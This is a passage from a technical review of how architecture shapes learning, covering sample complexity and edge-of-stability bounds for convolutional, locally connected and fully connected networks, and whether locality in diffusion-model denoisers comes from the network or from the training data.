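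With a wider filter, more than one set of weights can fit the training data, and gradient descent determines which one the network learns. To copy (1, 1, −1, −1), a filter of width 2 must again have the weights (1, 0). For a filter of width 4, copying this input gives only two independent equations for the four weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent learns (1/2, 0, −1/2, 0), which turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1/2, 0, −1/2, 0) instead of copying it. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in five-layer ReLU networks. As they widened the filters from 5×5 to 57×57, the copies became blurrier, and the widest filters led to the constant function.

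Very deep convolutional networks ignore their input because their untrained layers blur it and training can lower the loss without it. In an untrained 20-layer network, the blurring is so strong that a simple classifier can no longer recognise digits from the hidden units beyond about the sixth layer. When the only training example is a 7, the network can learn to draw the 7 without using the input. This takes many layers because a shared filter treats all positions alike except near the edges, where zeros surround the image, so the network has to build the 7 inwards from there.

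Unlike in two-layer linear networks, the number of channels also mattered. Two channels are enough to represent the identity for greyscale images, but five-layer networks with three channels often lost the middle of the picture, while those with 1,024 channels did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that unlucky starting weights do more harm when there are few channels.

These experiments cannot show whether the small filters or the shared weights matter more, because a convolutional network has both. A locally connected network can separate their effects because it has small filters but uses a different one at every position.

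### How many examples each architecture needs

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional network can, so the functions it can represent do not alone explain why it would need more training examples. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses the rotation argument, which is that gradient descent on a fully connected network does equally well on a task and on every rotated or reflected version of it.

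In the simplest example, each input has d entries, all zero except one at a random position. That entry is 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Suppose no training example has its non-zero entry at position i. Reversing the sign of entry i then doesn't change the training set, so the trained network is equally likely to output +1 for the input with 1 at position i and for the input with −1 there. The correct labels for these two inputs are opposite, so the network is wrong half the time at such a position. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the positions are missing, so the expected error is at least 1/4.

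A convolutional network that multiplies every entry by one shared weight and adds up the results needs only one training example, which determines the sign of the weight. A locally connected network with a separate weight for each position does no better than the fully connected one, because the weight for a position missing from the training data keeps its random starting value. The convolutional network's advantage in this task therefore comes entirely from weight sharing.

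The general argument is to count the versions of a task that the training procedure treats alike. Li and colleagues take normally distributed inputs with 2d entries, and the task is to decide whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network that learns this task must be able to learn every rotated version too. Identifying one version to a fixed accuracy takes a number of bits proportional to d². The inputs have the same distribution in every version, so only the labels help, and each label provides at most one bit. The network therefore needs at least on the order of d² examples, while the number a suitable convolutional network needs does not depend on d.

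Adam breaks the symmetry under rotations, but a fully connected network trained with it still treats all orderings of the pixels alike. Li and colleagues apply this to a task where each input is a line of d pixels, two of them white. The label depends on whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 1/4, while the number of examples a convolutional network needs again does not grow with d.

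In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) designed a task that separates all three architectures. Each input consists of k patches with d entries each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed signal vector of length 1, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Every entry of the input also has noise of variance σ². This is a crude model of a photograph in which an object may appear anywhere.

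Up to constant and logarithmic factors, a fully connected network needs at least σ²k²d examples. A locally connected network needs at least σ²kd, and σ²k(k + d) are enough. For a convolutional network, σ²(k + d) are enough. With 64 patches of 64 entries, these formulas give 262,144σ² for the fully connected network, between 4,096σ² and 8,192σ² for the locally connected one, and 128σ² for the convolutional one.

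The two factors of k have separate causes. Only about one example in k has the signal in any given patch, so a network without weight sharing, which must learn the signal separately for each patch, needs more examples by a factor of k. A fully connected network also has no built-in information about which entries belong to the same patch. After an unknown rotation, the signal for each patch could point in almost any direction in a space of kd dimensions instead of d, which increases the number of examples needed by the second factor of k.

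The two sufficient numbers come from an analysis of gradient descent with an added step that keeps each filter's length from exceeding 1. The first update points each filter slightly towards the signal. The hidden units ignore inputs below a threshold, so they can now screen out most patches that contain only noise. The second update then brings the filters close to the signal. Lahoti and colleagues think the extra k in k + d may come from their analysis or from using gradient descent.

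*Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) had earlier separated the three architectures on a regression task with normally distributed inputs. The target contains 2d differences of squares, each from a pair of neighbouring entries, and swapping the entries of a pair reverses the sign of its difference. With the usual starting weights, training a locally connected network treats the two orders of every pair alike, so the network has to learn 2d signs from the data. A network with a shared filter can use one pair to learn about the others.

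| Task | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, sums of squares | at least d² | not studied | constant |
| Wang and Wu | at least d² | about d | at most log² d |
| Lahoti and colleagues | at least k²d | between kd and k(k + d) | at most k + d |

The table leaves out constants, noise levels and smaller logarithmic factors. Fully connected and locally connected networks can also represent functions that solve these tasks, so the lower bounds concern the solution that training finds. Wang and Wu's upper bounds hold for the minimum of a loss with an explicit penalty on the weights, which plain gradient descent may not find. All these tasks are also designed to suit convolution, and a single shared filter would be a disadvantage if the signal looked different in every patch.

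*On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) bounds the difference between training error and error on new data for all networks whose weights stay below a given size, regardless of how the weights were found. Sharing weights in a pattern unrelated to shifts can give the same bound as convolution if the weights at each position multiply orthogonal combinations of the inputs. Small filters improve the bound further: with 3×3 filters on a 28×28 image that wraps around at the edges, its main term shrinks to about a tenth. But this comparison assumes weights of equal size, and a network with small filters may need larger weights to fit the same data.

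### The edge of stability

Locality can also limit which solutions gradient descent can stay near. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training moves away from the minimum. In many networks, the largest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) rises during training until it is close to 2/η, then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

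Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study two-layer networks with squared error. They consider all settings of the weights at which the largest curvature of the loss is at most 2/η, whether or not gradient descent would reach them. The network takes J patches of m entries each from every input. A hidden unit with filter w and threshold b computes ReLU(w·p − b) for each patch p. The network averages each unit's results over the patches, multiplies the average by that unit's output weight v, and adds up these products and a constant.

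For a network that fits the training data exactly, they show that

the sum over the units of |v|·‖w‖·g ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

Without the factor g, the left side would be an ordinary measure of the size of a two-layer network, the path norm. The factor depends on the unit's direction u = w/‖w‖ and its scaled threshold t = b/‖w‖. If X is a patch drawn at random from the training set, then

g = E[ReLU(u·X − t)] · √(q² + ‖r‖²),

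where E is the average over all patches, q is the share of patches that activate the unit, and r is the average of X after replacing every patch that does not activate the unit with zero. If the loss is not zero, the right side of the inequality has an additional term that grows with its square root.

The derivation uses the same inequality as that of the induced regularisers for linear networks. At zero loss, the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the network's output. Each unit contributes (‖w‖·E[ReLU(u·X − t)])² to this squared length from its output weight, and (|v|·√(q² + ‖r‖²))² from its filter and threshold. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, these two terms add up to at least 2·|v|·‖w‖·g. The network's constant output term contributes 1 more. Requiring the total to be at most 2/η gives the bound.

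A filter's gradient is a combination of the input patches that activate it, so the architecture affects training by determining what those patches are. In a fully connected network, each patch is a whole input. With small receptive fields, only the arrangement of the patches matters.

A unit that activates on many patches has a large g, so the bound keeps its weights small. If a unit activates on only one of N patches, and that patch has length 1, then g = √2·(1 − t)/N². For a thousand patches this is at most about 0.0000014, so the bound hardly limits the unit, which can then memorise the label of one example. Whether the bound prevents this kind of memorisation therefore depends on whether a unit can pick out a single patch.

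### Two ways to cut up the same input

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that have nine entries. They draw a point (z_1, z_2, z_3) at random from the surface of a sphere and put two zeros after each coordinate:

(z_1, 0, 0, z_2, 0, 0, z_3, 0, 0).

If the patches are blocks of three neighbouring entries, they are (z_1, 0, 0), (z_2, 0, 0) and (z_3, 0, 0). All of them lie on one line, and so does every update to a filter. A threshold can cut off only one end of this line, so a unit that activates on a patch in the middle also activates on every patch between that patch and one end.

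If each patch instead takes every third entry, the first patch is the whole point (z_1, z_2, z_3) and the other two contain only zeros. The first patches lie on a sphere, so a plane can separate any one of them from the others. Each training input therefore has a patch that a single unit can memorise.

The strength of the bound depends heavily on the layout. A coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In the block layout, a unit that points along the line with threshold 0 therefore activates on half of the patches and has g = 0.14. For step size 0.2, the bound limits |v|·‖w‖ to about 32. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers g to 0.0013 and allows about 3,300, so even in this layout the bound is weak near the ends. In the other layout, a thousand inputs give 3,000 patches. A unit that activates on only one of them has g below 0.0000002, and |v|·‖w‖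 can exceed 28 million.

The two layouts also differ in which functions they can represent. With blocks, the network can only apply the same function to each coordinate and average the results, while the other layout allows any function of the three coordinates. The example shows how the stability condition depends on the patches, but this restriction would also make the two networks behave differently on new data.

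### A guarantee for spherical data, and where it fails

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Liang and colleagues bound the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and error on new data. The bound covers every network that satisfies the stability condition and has outputs of limited size. With n training examples, it shrinks at least as fast as n raised to the power

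−(d − m)(d + 3) / (6d² − 2md + 6d − 6m).

With patches of 9 entries in 100 dimensions, the power is −0.16, and for fixed m it approaches −1/6 as d grows. For fully connected networks, the stability condition gives no useful guarantee on such data, because a plane can cut off any point on a sphere from all the others. Patches that contain a small part of each input mostly lie well inside the unit ball, so a plane that cuts off one patch usually cuts off many others.

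This guarantee is weak in practice. The bound shrinks as the −1/6 power of the amount of data, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The power does not get worse in high dimensions, but the bound also contains a factor that depends on d, and the theorem does not specify how. A small gap also does not imply a small error, since a network that always outputs zero has a small gap.

In simulations, the gap shrank faster than the theorem requires, with powers of −0.34 at 100 dimensions, −0.69 at 200 and −0.86 at 400. The fully connected network had a power of −0.03, but Liang and colleagues report that figure for 10 dimensions, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

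The guarantee fails if the training patches are easy to separate. Suppose no patch is longer than 1 and every example with a non-zero label has a patch of length exactly 1 that occurs nowhere else in the training set. The network can then memorise the training set by using one unit for each of these examples, which activates only on that patch and outputs the example's label. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of such a network can be as low as 1 + (D² + 2/J²)/n, where D is the size of the largest label. For a thousand examples with labels ±1 and nine patches each, this is about 1.001, so the network is stable at a step size of 0.2, which allows curvature up to 10.

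Gradient descent need not find such a network just because one exists. But in an experiment with random patches on a sphere, training did fit noisy labels while the curvature stayed near 10. Many units ended up with large weights and activated on only a few patches, as in the construction.

### Patches of real photographs

To find out which case applies to photographs, Liang and colleagues took ten million 3×3 patches from CIFAR-10. A patch has 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours), and three directions account for 90 percent of the variance among patches. A whole image has 3,072 numbers, and it takes more than 100 directions to account for the same share. They also measured how hard it is to cut off a typical point with a plane. Patches usually lay deeper inside their cloud of points than whole images did, so it would be harder for a unit to isolate one.

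They then trained a convolutional and a fully connected network of the same width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, using a step size of 0.2. After about 3,000 passes through the data, the largest curvature was near 10 in both. The fully connected network went on to fit the noise. The convolutional network's training loss stayed near the noise level, and its error on new data was much lower than the fully connected network's.

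This is what the theory predicts, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the stability condition. A hidden unit in the convolutional network has 27 input weights instead of 3,072, and averaging over positions discards each patch's location. The network may resist noise partly because these differences make it less able to represent noise.

Liang and colleagues also mention experiments by Feng Wang and colleagues with vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches before processing it. On images of 128×128 pixels, reducing the patches from 16×16 to 8×8 pixels raised accuracy from 78.1 to 81.0 percent. Producing the same number of patches by interpolating between the large ones raised it only to 78.2 percent, so the gain comes from the smaller size of the patches rather than their greater number. The theory may not explain this gain, because it covers only two-layer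 networks and small patches also preserve more detail.

Liang and colleagues prove a version of the stability bound without weight sharing, for locally connected networks in which every position has its own filters, thresholds and output weights. The factor g at each position is then computed from only the training patches at that position. They derive a guarantee for spherical data in this case too. Their proofs do not cover one intermediate architecture, with shared filters but free output weights at each position, because contributions from different positions can then cancel. The linear convolutional networks in the earlier sections have this architecture, but with linear units.

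### Learning from a convolutional teacher

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) examines how quickly each architecture learns. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, labels the inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Each input has P positions with D features each. The teacher applies one filter at every position, passes each result through a smooth S-shaped function and adds up the P results. The student is either another convolutional network or a locally connected one with filters of the same width. Every training step uses a new example.

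When D is large, the student's error depends on only a few numbers, such as the inner products between its filters and the teacher's. Mori and Weber derive differential equations for these numbers. The equations are exact in the limit of infinite D, and simulations with D = 1,000 follow them closely.

If the features at different positions are uncorrelated, weight sharing makes learning exactly P times faster throughout training, where P is the number of positions. With four positions, the locally connected network has the same error after 4,000 examples as the convolutional network after 1,000. The shared filter learns from all P positions in each example, while each separate filter learns from only one. Both networks follow the same path to the same function, so sharing changes only the speed. Lahoti and colleagues similarly found that sharing reduced the number of examples needed by a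 factor of about the number of patches.

A student whose filter is wider than the teacher's learns more slowly. It needs a number of examples proportional to D·log D, while a student whose filter has the same width as the teacher's needs a number proportional to D. Mori and Weber found this by solving their equations numerically for uncorrelated positions and filters that cover at most P − 2 positions.

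The delay arises because a wide filter can hold the teacher's filter in several places. If the teacher's filter has width 1 and the student's has width 3, placing the teacher's filter on the left, in the middle or on the right gives the same function, because the network sums over all positions. Early in training, the student's filter overlaps almost equally with the left and right solutions, and the error stops falling. A perfectly symmetric student would stay on this plateau, but random starting weights make one side slightly stronger, by an amount of order 1/√D. This difference grows exponentially and becomes large after a time proportional to log D, when the filter settles in one place and the error drops.

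### When correlated positions favour separate filters

Neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other, so Mori and Weber also studied inputs in which every pair of positions has correlation c. With such inputs, weight sharing can raise the initial error even without label noise. With four positions, c = 0.5 and a teacher whose weights have the same typical size as the student's starting weights, the convolutional student begins with an error of 6.5 and the locally connected one with 4.6. This is because a shared random filter produces similar errors at correlated positions, which add up, while separate random filters produce unrelated errors, which partly cancel. In their simulation with these settings, the locally connected network also learned faster at the same learning rate.

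With noisy labels, the same effect persists at the end of training. Every noisy label pushes the weights slightly off target, so a constant learning rate η leaves a residual error. For small η and label noise of variance σ², this error is

(ησ²/π) · P/√(1 + 2T) for the locally connected network, and

(ησ²/π) · [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)] for the convolutional one,

where T measures the size of the teacher's weights. The second term in the brackets comes from the correlated mistakes and grows roughly with the square of the number of positions. With six positions, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the convolutional network's residual error is 3.2 times as large.

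This comparison uses the same learning rate for both networks, which favours the locally connected one. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant rate for each network and each length of training, the locally connected network had the lower error after short training on strongly correlated inputs, but the convolutional network had the lower error after long training. The best rate for the convolutional network was lower. Because the residual error is proportional to the rate, the lower rate reduced the error by more than the correlated mistakes increased it. The stronger the correlation, the longer the convolutional network takes to reach a lower error than the locally connected one.

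The two papers from 2026 study different problems, which may be why they seem to disagree about which property matters. Liang and colleagues reuse a fixed training set and ask which stable solutions could have memorised it. Their guarantee requires small patches but not weight sharing. Mori and Weber use every example once, so there is nothing to memorise, and they count the examples needed to recover the teacher. In their setting, weight sharing makes learning P times faster, and the right filter width saves only a logarithmic factor.

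"Local" also means different things in the two papers. In the spherical theorem, a patch contains a small part of the input, and the benefit comes from the patch's low dimension. Mori and Weber fix the number of positions and let the number of features at each position grow, so even their narrowest filter covers a high-dimensional patch. A locally connected network can therefore satisfy the bound of Liang and colleagues and still need P times as many examples as a convolutional one to learn the same function.

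## Image generators: does locality come from the network or the data?

In the classifiers, small filters limited which inputs each hidden unit could receive. Many image generators also compute each output pixel mainly from a small neighbourhood of the input, including some whose architecture does not require it. Researchers disagree about whether the network or the training images cause this.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, we multiply an image by √α, add Gaussian noise of variance 1 − α to every pixel, and fit a network, the denoiser, to estimate the original image with the smallest squared error. The number α ranges from 1 (no noise) to 0 (pure noise). To generate an image, we start from pure noise and move it in small steps towards the denoiser's estimate, lowering the noise level as we go.

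A model that generates new images cannot have fully minimised its training loss, because a denoiser that did so would only reproduce training images. The squared error is smallest when the estimate is the average of all training images, each weighted by the probability that the noisy image x came from it. The weight of training image x_i is proportional to exp(−‖x − √α·x_i‖²/(2(1 − α))). As the noise level falls, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. Each step then moves x closer to that image, which raises its weight further, until x becomes a copy of it.

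### New images from training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this failure to two properties of convolutional denoisers. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and the same function applies at every position (equivariance). They derived the denoiser with the smallest error among all functions with these two properties.

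The squared error is a sum over pixels, so one can solve the problem for each pixel separately. If only the surrounding patch is available, the best estimate of a pixel is an average over the centre pixels of training patches, weighted by how likely each patch is to have produced the noisy one. Equivariance removes information about position, so the average must include patches from every position in every training image.

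Kamb and Ganguli write the result as a score, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel. Let x[p] be the noisy pixel at position p, s the noisy patch around it, and q_0 the central pixel of a training patch q. The equivariant local score is

M[p] = (1/(1 − α)) · the sum over all training patches q of W(q)·(√α·q_0 − x[p]),

where W(q) is exp(−‖s − √α·q‖²/(2(1 − α))), divided by the sum of the same expression over all training patches. With a patch as large as the image and no equivariance, this is the score of the perfect denoiser.

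Suppose the training set has two images on the ring of four, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1). At α = 0.8, take the noisy image (0.9, 0.6, −0.4, −0.7). Its entries have a positive sum, so the perfect denoiser gives more weight to the first image and estimates 0.95 for every pixel. A local denoiser with patches of three pixels estimates (1.00, 1.00, −0.98, −0.71). This estimate moves the noisy image towards (1, 1, −1, −1), which is not in the training set.

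Kamb and Ganguli prove that if this process converges, each pixel in the final image equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. In the example, each pixel must match the majority of its patch. On the ring of four, six images meet this condition, namely the two training images and the four shifts of (1, 1, −1, −1). On a ring of 32 pixels, nearly 4.9 million images do.

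Locality and equivariance both affect what the model can generate. Equivariance alone would let it generate only shifted copies of the training images, while a model with locality alone could combine patches from different images but would have to keep each patch in its original position. Padding the edges with zeros partly restores information about position, because a patch that contains padding can match only training patches at the same distance from the edge.

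### How well the formula predicts trained networks

The theory does not determine the patch width, which is the only quantity Kamb and Ganguli fit to a trained network. For each noise level, they compared the network's estimates with the formula's at several widths and chose the width that typically agreed best. The chosen patches shrink as the noise level falls, down to 3×3 pixels.

They then started the formula and the network from the same random noise and compared the finished images, testing two convolutional architectures, a ResNet and a UNet. The ResNet's receptive field (the part of the input that can affect an output pixel) is at most 17×17 of the 32×32 pixels. The UNet shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, and its receptive field covers the whole image. The table gives the median r² between predicted and actual pixels over 100 images, where 1 is perfect agreement.

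| Network and prediction | CIFAR10 | FashionMNIST | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, equivariant local score | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, perfect denoiser | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| UNet, equivariant local score | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| UNet, perfect denoiser | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

For the ResNet on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, the paper's main text gives 0.90 instead, still far above the perfect denoiser's value. The formula also predicts particular mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, sometimes generate trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

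On CelebA, a set of aligned face photographs, a version of the formula that takes patches only from the same position predicts the UNet's outputs better, with a median r² of 0.90. The UNet's large receptive field provides information about each pixel's position, which is useful when eyes and mouths always appear in the same places.

The prediction is less accurate when the network has self-attention layers, which let every position use information from every other. For a UNet with such layers trained on CIFAR10, the median r² is 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch widths calibrated on their ResNet, which may explain some of the drop. Most often, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula gave a similar but less coherent mosaic.

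### Local behaviour without local architecture

The UNet's architecture allows every output pixel to depend on the whole image, yet formulas with small patches predict its output well. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern more widely. They compared four denoisers trained on CIFAR10, two of them transformers, with the perfect denoiser. All four were close to it at high and low noise levels and differed from it in similar ways at intermediate levels.

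Niedoba and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in each input pixel alters a given output pixel. In one UNet, half of the total sensitivity fell within a 13×13 patch at a high noise level and within a 3×3 patch at a low one. They then built a denoiser without training, by averaging overlapping estimates from patches at fixed positions, and its outputs resembled those of all four networks. They conclude that image denoisers share a local inductive bias regardless of architecture. But the four networks also had the same training images, which could equally explain why they all behave locally.

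Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the training data. They object that Kamb and Ganguli have to measure the patch width in the same network whose behaviour they want to explain. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues instead use the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, to derive from the training images how strongly each output pixel depends on each input pixel.

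This denoiser splits an image into the principal components of the training set, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation. If the data have variance v along a component and the noise has variance σ², the denoiser multiplies that component by v/(v + σ²). It keeps components that vary much more than the noise and suppresses the others. In varied photographs, the high-variance components are mostly smooth, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

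A small example shows how locality follows from correlations alone. Suppose images on the ring of four have pixels of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposite pixels. With noise of variance 10, the best linear estimate of a pixel gives each neighbour 46 percent of the weight of the pixel itself, and the opposite pixel 20 percent. With noise of variance 1, these figures fall to 28 and 2 percent, and with noise of variance 0.1, each neighbour's figure is 7 percent. As the noise decreases, the pixel's own value becomes more reliable, so correlated pixels add less to the estimate. The neighbourhood shrinks as it does in trained networks, although the calculation does not assume convolution.

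### Tests of the data explanation

On CIFAR10, Lukoianov and colleagues found that a UNet and a transformer had sensitivity patterns similar to each other and to those of the linear denoiser. On CelebA-HQ, another set of centred faces, the UNet's patterns followed the correlations between parts of a face, such as the two eyes. These patterns varied with position and were not compact.

In their most direct test, they kept the architecture and added a faint W to every CIFAR10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour. The addition averages to zero over all images, but it makes the pixels of the W vary together. At low noise levels, a UNet trained from scratch on these images developed a W-shaped sensitivity, whereas training on the unmodified images had produced sensitivity to a small neighbourhood around the pixel. Convolutional layers evidently do not force this UNet to be local.

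Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in the local formula with masks derived from the linear denoiser, which keep only the input pixels with enough weight. They compared several predictions with the images from a trained UNet without attention. The table gives the average r² over 128 images.

| Prediction | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | AFHQv2 (animals) | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
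| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | −1.24 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Square patches from all positions | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Measured patches, same position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Masks from pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Same UNet, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

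The second and third rows give results from the paper's own implementations of the methods of Kamb and Ganguli and of Niedoba and colleagues. On all five datasets, the linear denoiser beats the square patches and the correlation-based masks do best. These values can't be compared with Kamb and Ganguli's medians, because the networks, sampling procedures and definitions of r² differ. But they do show that a prediction derived from the data can outperform one whose patch sizes come from the network.

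The new method still has an adjustable threshold for including a pixel in the mask. On FashionMNIST, changing it moved r² from 0.56 to −0.41. The last row shows that all the formulas miss much of what two training runs of the same UNet have in common, especially on the two MNIST datasets.

Niedoba and colleagues got a less favourable result for the linear denoiser on CIFAR10. They compared generated images using features from a network that detects copied pictures. Images from their patch method had a similarity of 0.55 to the trained networks' images, compared with 0.34 for both the linear and the perfect denoiser. A linear denoiser may therefore match average pixel values well but miss much of an image's content.

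*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022), cited in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), reports that localised filters can also emerge from image statistics in fully connected networks. This supports the data explanation, because a fully connected layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so any preference for compact groups of pixels has to come from the images.

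The data explanation is also incomplete. The perfect denoiser depends on the same images and correlations, yet it is not local and only copies training images. Pixel correlations determine the sensitivity of a linear or nearly linear denoiser, but they do not explain why a trained network should be nearly linear. Something about the architecture or the training must keep the network from approaching the perfect denoiser.

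### Changing the network or changing the images

The two explanations make different predictions when one changes the network and the images separately.

| Change | If the architecture causes locality | If the data cause locality |
|---|---|---|
| Different network, same images | Sensitivity follows the receptive field and weight sharing | Sensitivity stays much the same |
| Different images, same network | Neighbourhoods stay compact, though their content changes | Sensitivity follows the new correlations, even over long distances |

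The experiments with faces and the letter W changed the images, and both suggest that locality comes from the data. Changing the network has given mixed results. UNets and transformers have similar sensitivities, as expected if locality comes from the data. But when Kamb and Ganguli replaced a ResNet's zero padding with circular padding, which removes information about position, the network trained on MNIST generated textures more than digits. The formula predicted this change, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the perfect denoiser.

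In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) tested the effect of architecture by training five UNet variants on the same 1,000 CelebA images. They then generated images from each variant using the same starting noise.

| UNet variant | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers (larger receptive field) | Mostly copies of training images |
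| Two pooling layers (smaller receptive field) | Strongly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three pooling layers, circular padding | Images that ignore position |

Levine and Weiss conclude that neither explanation is sufficient. The data were the same throughout, so data statistics alone cannot determine whether a model copies. Receptive field size cannot be the whole explanation either, because it is the same in the standard network and the last two variants, yet they generate very different images.

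This is good evidence against a strong version of the data explanation, that the architecture hardly matters. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about sensitivity, which Levine and Weiss did not measure in these networks. Lukoianov and colleagues accept in their revised abstract of October 2025 that architecture influences image quality, and describe its primary role as capturing the locality patterns in the data. The small training set also makes copying easier, and an extra pooling layer usually adds weights as well as enlarging the receptive field.

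Levine and Weiss also show that the architecture determines which properties of the training data can affect the generated images. A linear denoiser generates images from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training set. They trained one on CelebA, generated a new dataset from it and trained a second linear denoiser on that dataset. The two models produced nearly the same images from the same noise, although one was trained on real faces and the other on blurry samples. A denoiser that is a polynomial of degree d depends on the data only through averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. When Levine and Weiss restricted polynomial denoisers to small patches, the models still did not generate realistic faces, so locality alone does not produce good new images.

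Two other papers from 2026 each build on one explanation without testing it against the other. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) accepts the data explanation and introduces a masking strategy for training to weaken excessive correlations between pixels. Its derivation of the effect on locality assumes normally distributed data and a locally linear denoiser, the conditions under which correlations determine sensitivity. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, start from the locality and equivariance of convolutional networks and derive how statistical dependence between distant pixels grows early in generation. They find the predicted growth in a toy example and on MNIST.

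A sharper test would rearrange the pixels of every training image in the same random order. The correlations would then connect scattered pixels, and the linear denoiser's sensitivity would shift to match. If the data alone determine sensitivity, a UNet's should shift in the same way. If the UNet still relied on compact neighbourhoods, or matched the correlations less closely than a fully connected network did, the difference would come from the architecture.

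### Available functions and untrained regions

Kamb and Ganguli's mechanism restricts which functions are available to the network. Their formula is the best denoiser that a local and equivariant network can represent, and it does not involve gradient descent. Its success is evidence that architecture shapes what a model generates, but not of implicit bias in the strict sense.

The restriction does not explain all of the locality, even in the ResNet. That network could use patches of 17×17 pixels at every noise level, but 3×3 patches match it best at low noise. Kamb and Ganguli conjecture that a network may use the largest patches for which it can represent the answer efficiently. With larger patches, it has to distinguish more training examples, and equivariance multiplies their number by 1,024 for an image of 32×32 pixels. If they are right, the limited number of weights would further restrict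 what the network can represent.

Implicit bias can still affect which denoiser training finds, because training covers only part of the space of noisy images. The loss averaged over all possible noise has a single minimum, the perfect denoiser. But at low noise levels, almost all the noisy images seen in training lie close to a training image. Lukoianov and colleagues call the regions between these clusters "sampling voids". Training hardly constrains the denoiser there, so many functions fit the training examples about equally well.

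A network's behaviour in these regions determines whether it can generate anything new. When Lukoianov and colleagues added a little noise to CIFAR10 test images, a trained network kept most of each image's coarse structure, while the perfect denoiser replaced each image with the nearest training image. The comparisons between UNets, ResNets and transformers cannot show that this behaviour comes from an architecture's implicit bias, because the networks may differ in which denoisers they can represent and in how well they fit the noisy training images.

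*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) leaves architecture out of its experiments for a similar reason, calling controlled comparisons between architectures "delicate". According to the paper, the architecture determines which functions are available, and the optimiser determines which of them is learned. This division is too simple, because in the linear networks the architecture also affects which function is learned.
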